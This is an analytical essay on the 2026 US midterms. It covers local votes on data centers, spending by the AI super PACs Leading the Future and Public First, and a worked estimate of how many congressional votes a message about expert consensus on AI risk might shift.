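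The progressive polling project Navigator used a format between the two extremes, letting 3,000 midterm voters choose five issues each. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39 percent jobs and the economy, and 33 percent corruption. AI is not among the six issues it lists as chosen by at least 30 percent of voters. In a recent Gallup poll, AI and data centers ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

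### Forty-one local votes on data centers

The clearest votes on AI-related issues were in towns and counties. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects.

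According to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same result after all the counting finished. Some reports give other totals. Engadget counted 45 measures the morning after the election, when five places had yet to publish results, and Reason says the opponents lost two contests instead of one.

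The margins were large. In Ohio, a ban on big facilities won 79 percent of the vote in Sunbury, and restrictions won 87 percent in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But these places were not a random sample of the country. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. They probably did so mostly where many neighbors already objected. Many measures were also milder than a ban. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and others only pause construction for 180 days.

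Opposition to data centers is widespread elsewhere too. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults by researchers writing for The Conversation (2026), 65 percent opposed building a data center in their community, as did 52 percent of Republicans.

### Could expert warnings have caused this?

The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent said they distrusted AI or the companies behind it, and one respondent in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment.

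Warnings about catastrophe are very unlikely to have produced the first three answers. A warning that AI may escape human control isn't about noise or water supplies, and a town that bans a data center doesn't make AI safer if the company builds it in the next county. The timing doesn't fit either, because Reason describes data centers as practically a non-issue in 2025, so opposition grew very quickly while voters' fear for humankind's future stayed about the same.

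The warnings are a more plausible source of the general distrust. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people with that view tended to oppose data centers near them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek webinar that AI executives had reinforced such anxieties by warning about job losses and other risks. However, people can expect AI to do more harm than good because of jobs, deepfakes or chatbots without thinking about catastrophe. The exit poll's question about voting also combined AI with data centers, so its 56 percent could consist mostly of people worried about their electricity bills.

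At least one politician repeated the warnings. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI might cause human extinction. Listeners therefore learned of insiders' worries from a Democrat who was attacking billionaires. On climate change, Republicans became more skeptical when Democrats delivered the message.

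### What the two AI networks spent

Both networks worked mainly through super PACs, US committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stricter safeguards, and its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

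Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections. Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

The totals in the table come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, and the figure for Public First is the group's own.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
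|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that its money worked better. If 34 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win and the other 14 had even chances, about 41 would have won without help. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. A group may still gain from helping a member who doesn't need it, since that member may later take its calls.

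Leading the Future's spending may not gain it the votes of the candidates it backs, though. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the main recipients of the group's support, called for federal AI guardrails after winning. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

The networks' totals add up to about $117 million, but Stan (2026) puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The lower figure comes from a tracker by the writer Molly White and covers 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals probably also include other spending, such as money spent on state races like the one in Florida. Even the higher figure is small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

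### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Over two-fifths of what the networks spent on primaries went to a single House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in June and finished second. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined figure at $21.3 million.

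Micah Lasher, who beat Bores for the nomination, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democratic voters in the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Leading the Future's ads may have caused Bores's defeat, or voters may have liked Lasher more. AI companies' allies could still present the result as a warning to anyone who writes an AI law.

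Seeing the author of an AI law lose after an $8 million campaign against him could still frighten other legislators, few of whom will study why he lost. But the race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### South Carolina and the national swing

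The general election race that attracted the most attention was for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, although White's count, published the morning after the election, was nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

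In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you." His group was on the other side of the fight over regulation, and the race is poor evidence for his claim. The money arrived in the final weeks because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat doesn't mean that the money hurt her. Andrews also didn't run on catastrophic risk. Her technology plans included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

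Republicans also lost Senate races in conservative states where AI groups had spent very little. In Kansas, these groups spent $81,000 supporting the Republican, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Voters gave Democrats their biggest majority in Congress in half a century, and the AP Voter Poll suggests that inflation and Trump were the main reasons. About two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in ten of those voted for a Democrat. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). If AI moved the margin by half a point, as in the calculation for Hodge's district, it could have decided only the closest races.

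Comparing candidates within the same party is a better test. *Reason* cites an analysis posted on social media in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats. This doesn't prove that the ads failed, because candidates in difficult districts may have been more likely to run them. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less to attack.

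Most Republicans backed by either network lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races. If voters had cared mainly about AI rules, the Republicans whom Public First supported should also have done well. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favor Republicans.

Other evidence suggests that AI helped the Democrats, but it is weaker than it looks. The survey in The Conversation found that people who opposed data centers preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 to 25 percent, and some association remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. However, Trump was praising data centers, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centers too. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having a data center nearby, yet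 most still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters. The poll comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show that the issue led anyone to switch votes.

Politicians may still have responded to the issue. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polling. If he is right, the governors were anticipating how voters would react. Election results tend to hide this kind of response, and in this case Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

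### New members and what they can change

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. They know from experience which provisions companies resist and which governors will sign. That knowledge should help when a committee drafts a federal bill.

Their effect on a roll call is smaller. Wiener succeeds another Democrat, who might well have voted the same way. Rutinel, who made his record on AI central to his campaign, beat a sitting Republican, Gabe Evans, so his seat is a better example of replacement. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. This spending suggests that warnings about AI can also influence a legislature by persuading a few rich donors, who then pay for advertising about whatever voters care about most, even if those voters never hear what experts think.

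Many other winners promised to act on data centers rather than on AI models. They included Brown in Ohio and the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). We can't infer from a promise to stop a data center how a politician would vote on outside safety tests. Public First also helped reelect Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

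The change of party control matters more than any single newcomer, because Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and floor votes. Representative Greg Casar wants the House majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised to issue many subpoenas to technology executives. Democratic leaders could also hold a roll-call vote on AI safety that they expect to lose, to put members' positions on record.

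Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump, who prefers to let AI companies largely regulate themselves, vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. The Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, thinks the parties are more likely to agree on narrower subjects like data privacy or children's use of chatbots, and expects the states to pass more laws if Congress stalls. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reporters of the 60-vote rule, and his group can achieve much of what it wants if 41 senators refuse to let a bill come to a vote.

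## A worked estimate of the votes an AI risk consensus could move

Nobody has traced the effect of a message about expert consensus on AI risk through public opinion to a roll-call vote. A rough estimate has to multiply figures for each step, borrowed from climate change, vaccination, Supreme Court nominations and gay rights. The results below illustrate scale and are not forecasts, because some of the inputs are guesses and the rest come from other issues.

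### The formula and its inputs

extra yes votes = reach × belief shift × fraction that lasts × support per point of belief × vote effect × members ÷ 100

The belief shift is in percentage points, so dividing by 100 at the end converts percentage points of probability into votes. Each input has a low, a middle and a high value.

1. Reach is the share of voters who notice the message. The values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 are guesses, with the middle one close to the 39 percent of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month.
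2. The belief shift is how far those people move in their own belief, for example that AI could cause a catastrophe. The low value of 4 points comes from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* and the middle value of 5 from van der Linden and colleagues' 2019 experiment. The high value of 6 comes from Bartoš and colleagues' Czech experiment, although what moved there was people's estimate of doctors' views.
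3. The fraction that lasts is how much of the shift remains when the legislature votes. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, surveyed people in four waves after showing them articles about climate change. Porter says in GW Today's *Study* that the gains were "fleeting" and that skeptical articles "all but eliminated" them, so the low value is 0.1. The Czech effect had not faded after eight months, so the high value is 1. The middle value of 0.5 is a guess.
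4. Support per point of belief comes from dividing one effect by another. In the 27-country test, the effect on support was 0.2 times the effect on belief. The ratio was about 0.4 in the American experiment and 0.7 in the Czech one, where vaccination stands in for support.
5. The vote effect is how many percentage points one more point of support adds to the average member's chance of voting yes. Predicted Senate votes on four Supreme Court nominees give 0.3 to 1.4, with 0.7 for both Bork and Thomas. The low and middle values are half of 0.3 and half of 0.7, because voters would pay less attention to an AI bill. The halving is a guess. The high value is the full 1.4, as if the bill were as famous as a nomination.

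AI research could supply the fourth input most easily. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how perceived AI risk and trust relate to support for weaker and stronger AI rules. An experiment would still have to show that changing perceived risk changes support for those rules.

The fifth input comes entirely from the Senate. Using it for the House as well is a simplification, but Krimmel and colleagues generally found no significant difference between the chambers in votes on gay rights.

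### Three cases

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (guess) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| × belief shift, in points | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| = average shift across all voters | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| × fraction that lasts (middle value a guess) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| = shift remaining at the vote | 0.04 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| × support per point of belief | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| = gain in policy support, in points | 0.008 | 0.4 | 2.52 |
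| × vote effect (partly a guess) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| = gain in the average member's chance of a yes vote, in points | 0.0012 | 0.14 | 3.53 |
| **Extra votes in the House** (× 435 ÷ 100) | **0.005** | **0.6** | **15.3** |
| **Extra votes in the Senate** (× 100 ÷ 100) | **0.001** | **0.14** | **3.5** |

In the middle case, the message would move a little over half a vote in the House and about a seventh of a vote in the Senate. In Dale Hodge's district of 300,000 voters, it would add 1,200 supporters of safety tests and make Hodge 0.14 percentage points more likely to vote for the tests if he were an average member.

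The high case is about 3,000 times the low one, mostly because multiplication compounds the differences. If each of the five high values independently had a one in five chance of being right, all five would be right one time in 3,125. They are probably not independent, though, because a serious AI accident could make more people notice the experts, remember what they said and watch how their representative voted. The true number could also be below the low case, since the 27-country test could not rule out that the message has no effect on support, or a slightly negative one.

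### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, which give 0.61 House votes.

| Input changed | House votes at its low value | House votes at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Belief shift | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Fraction that lasts | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Support per point of belief | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Vote effect | 0.26 | 2.44 |

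The estimate is most sensitive to how long the effect lasts and how legislators respond, where the evidence is much thinner, and least sensitive to the belief shift, which psychologists have measured most often. This ranking depends partly on how wide the guessed ranges are, but varying any single input within its range doesn't raise the total above three votes.

A more intensive message could shift beliefs much further, but it would reach fewer people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates of the risk after the Harvard event and none lowered them. The study had no control group, and the attendees had chosen to come. A similar event for 300 of Hodge's voters would reach only 0.1 percent of them. If all 300 became new supporters of safety tests, support in the district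 would rise by 0.1 points, a quarter of the gain in the middle case.

The vote effect can add the most votes, so this section checks it against two past changes in public opinion. According to Krimmel and colleagues' data, average district support for protecting gay people from job discrimination rose from 62 to 73 percent between 1998 and 2007. A vote effect of 1.4 would predict a rise of about 15 points in the share of House members voting for this protection, and an effect of 0.35 would predict a rise of about 4. The share fell from 59 to 56 percent. Support for allowing gay people in the military rose by 11 points between 1993 and 2010. The share of House members on the pro-gay side, averaged over two votes in each year, rose from 53 to about 57 percent, or roughly 0.3 points for each point of added support.

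The comparison is crude because these bills differed, but it suggests that the middle value is more realistic than the high one. Krimmel and colleagues got a figure of about 5 points by comparing districts. That figure would imply a rise of 55 points on job discrimination, which is impossible from a starting point of 59 percent.

Individual members who voted twice on the same gay rights issue switched sides in only 6.3 percent of cases. When members switched from voting against gay rights to voting for them, support in their districts and states had risen by an average of 8 points between the two votes, 20 times the gain in the middle case.

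### Where the product misleads

The belief and support figures assume that half the public starts out in favor. If 80 percent already favor a policy, as is roughly the case for a federal AI agency, the same message adds about 30 percent fewer supporters, and the middle case falls from 0.6 House votes to 0.4. The effect also depends on the new supporters' party. Kastellec and colleagues found that a new supporter in a senator's own party could have up to six times the effect of one outside it. At that ratio, a gain entirely among the other party's voters would have about 70 percent less effect than one split equally between the parties.

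An average of 0.6 votes is also a poor guide to whether a bill passes. If members decided independently, that average would mean about a 46 percent chance of at least one extra yes vote and a 0.4 percent chance of four or more. So the message could well save a bill that was one vote short, would almost never save one that was four short, and would make no difference to a bill already set to pass by 50 votes. In practice, members often change their votes in blocs, which makes large changes more likely and small ones less likely.

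Some extra votes are also more useful than others. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to The Rio Times' *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races* (2026). If all of them backed an AI safety bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Applying the average effect to the 44 Republicans gives 0.06 extra votes in the middle case and 1.6 in the high case. To override a veto, supporters would also need 290 votes in the House. Democrats had 260 House seats in early December with two runoffs to come, according to RedState's *What Are the Odds?* (2026). They would therefore need up to 30 Republicans, but the high case gives about six.

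The formula assumes that a vote will happen. If the chance of one is 1 in 10, the middle case falls to 0.06 House votes. Party leaders can also put a popular measure inside a larger bill that their members feel they have to support. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* reports that 68 percent of voters in New Jersey's 7th district are worried about global warming. Their representative, Republican Tom Kean Jr., still voted for the 2025 budget law that cut clean energy credits. A vote effect estimated from a clean yes-or-no question would not have predicted his vote.

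Finally, one cannot simply add up the effects of several messages. Two messages that each independently reach 40 percent of voters together reach 64 percent, not 80. An opposing campaign would reduce the total, perhaps more in one party than the other, since GW Today reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the climate consensus after reading skeptical articles.

### Making voters care instead of changing their minds

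The product also leaves out salience. It is zero for a message that converts nobody, even if the message makes existing supporters angry enough to vote against their representative.

In the original example, voting no on safety tests cost Hodge 1,800 votes and voting yes cost him 4,800. There are two ways to make the costs equal:

- **By conversion,** support would have to rise from 60 to 80 percent. He would then lose 1 percent of 240,000 supporters or 4 percent of 60,000 opponents, which is 2,400 votes either way. A campaign would need to convert 60,000 people.
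- **By salience,** 3,000 existing supporters would have to become willing to desert him, bringing that group to 4,800. They are 1 percent of the district's voters.

Conversion therefore requires changing 20 times as many people. But each of those 3,000 would have to be willing to abandon a candidate they otherwise prefer, which is a much bigger change than giving a different answer in a survey. The comparison also assumes that opponents of the tests don't become more motivated in response.

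### How many voters could threaten an incumbent?

An incumbent can lose votes only from people who would otherwise vote for him. Each one who switches to the main challenger cuts his lead by two votes, so an incumbent ahead by 1,000 votes loses if 501 switch.

Suppose that H people in a district weigh AI heavily and half of them normally vote for the incumbent. Suppose also that 80 percent of people on each side favor safety tests, and that a quarter of those who disagree with their usual candidate on the tests switch. All three assumptions are guesses. If the incumbent votes against the tests:

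- He loses 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1 H votes.
- He gains 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025 H votes from people who usually support his opponent but dislike the tests.
- His net loss is 0.075 H, so H has to be about 13 times the number of switchers needed.

The table applies this to three Republicans who won narrowly in 2026. The vote counts come from The Rio Times for Salazar, National Law Review's *Recounts, Concessions, and a Different Delegation* for Rouzer, and the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* (2026) for Hurd. None of the three had faced a recorded floor vote on frontier AI safety, so they are only examples of realistic margins.

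| Incumbent | Winning margin | Net switchers needed | Voters who must weigh AI heavily | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| María Elvira Salazar (Florida) | 1,086 | 544 | 7,300 | 3% |
| David Rouzer (North Carolina) | 2,311 | 1,156 | 15,400 | 5% |
| Jeff Hurd (Colorado) | 6,308 | 3,155 | 42,100 | 13% |

In the 2026 polls, 1 percent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, and 23 percent called AI and data centers crucial. All three incumbents would have survived if the share were 1 percent and lost if it were 23 percent. In a district of Hodge's size, 1 percent of voters would endanger only a member winning by fewer than 450 votes, while 23 percent would endanger one winning by up to 10,350 votes, or about 3.5 percentage points. This margin is smaller than the 6 percent given earlier for Hodge because the earlier figure included people who had never planned to vote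 for him.

For a Republican incumbent, fewer than half of the people who weigh AI heavily may be his own voters. In the survey behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The assumption that a quarter would switch is also untested. *Supreme Court as an Electoral Issue* finds that agreeing with a senator's votes on judges strongly predicts voting for that senator, but people who already like a senator may come to agree with those votes.

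Very few incumbents win by such small margins, but members can't know in advance whether they will be among them. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, won by nearly 17 points in 2024 and lost by 317 votes out of about 325,000 in 2026. He would have kept his seat if 159 of his opponent's voters had switched to him. A member with a 17-point lead can reasonably bet on ignoring a small group of determined voters, but after a national swing that group could decide the seat.

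Data centers show how politicians behave when they think such a group exists. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee called the issue an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, their candidate in Ohio. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt to new data center permits as opposition grew. His opponent still told voters that the halt was "in name only." More people had come to oppose data centers as well as to care about them, so salience alone doesn't explain how these politicians reacted.
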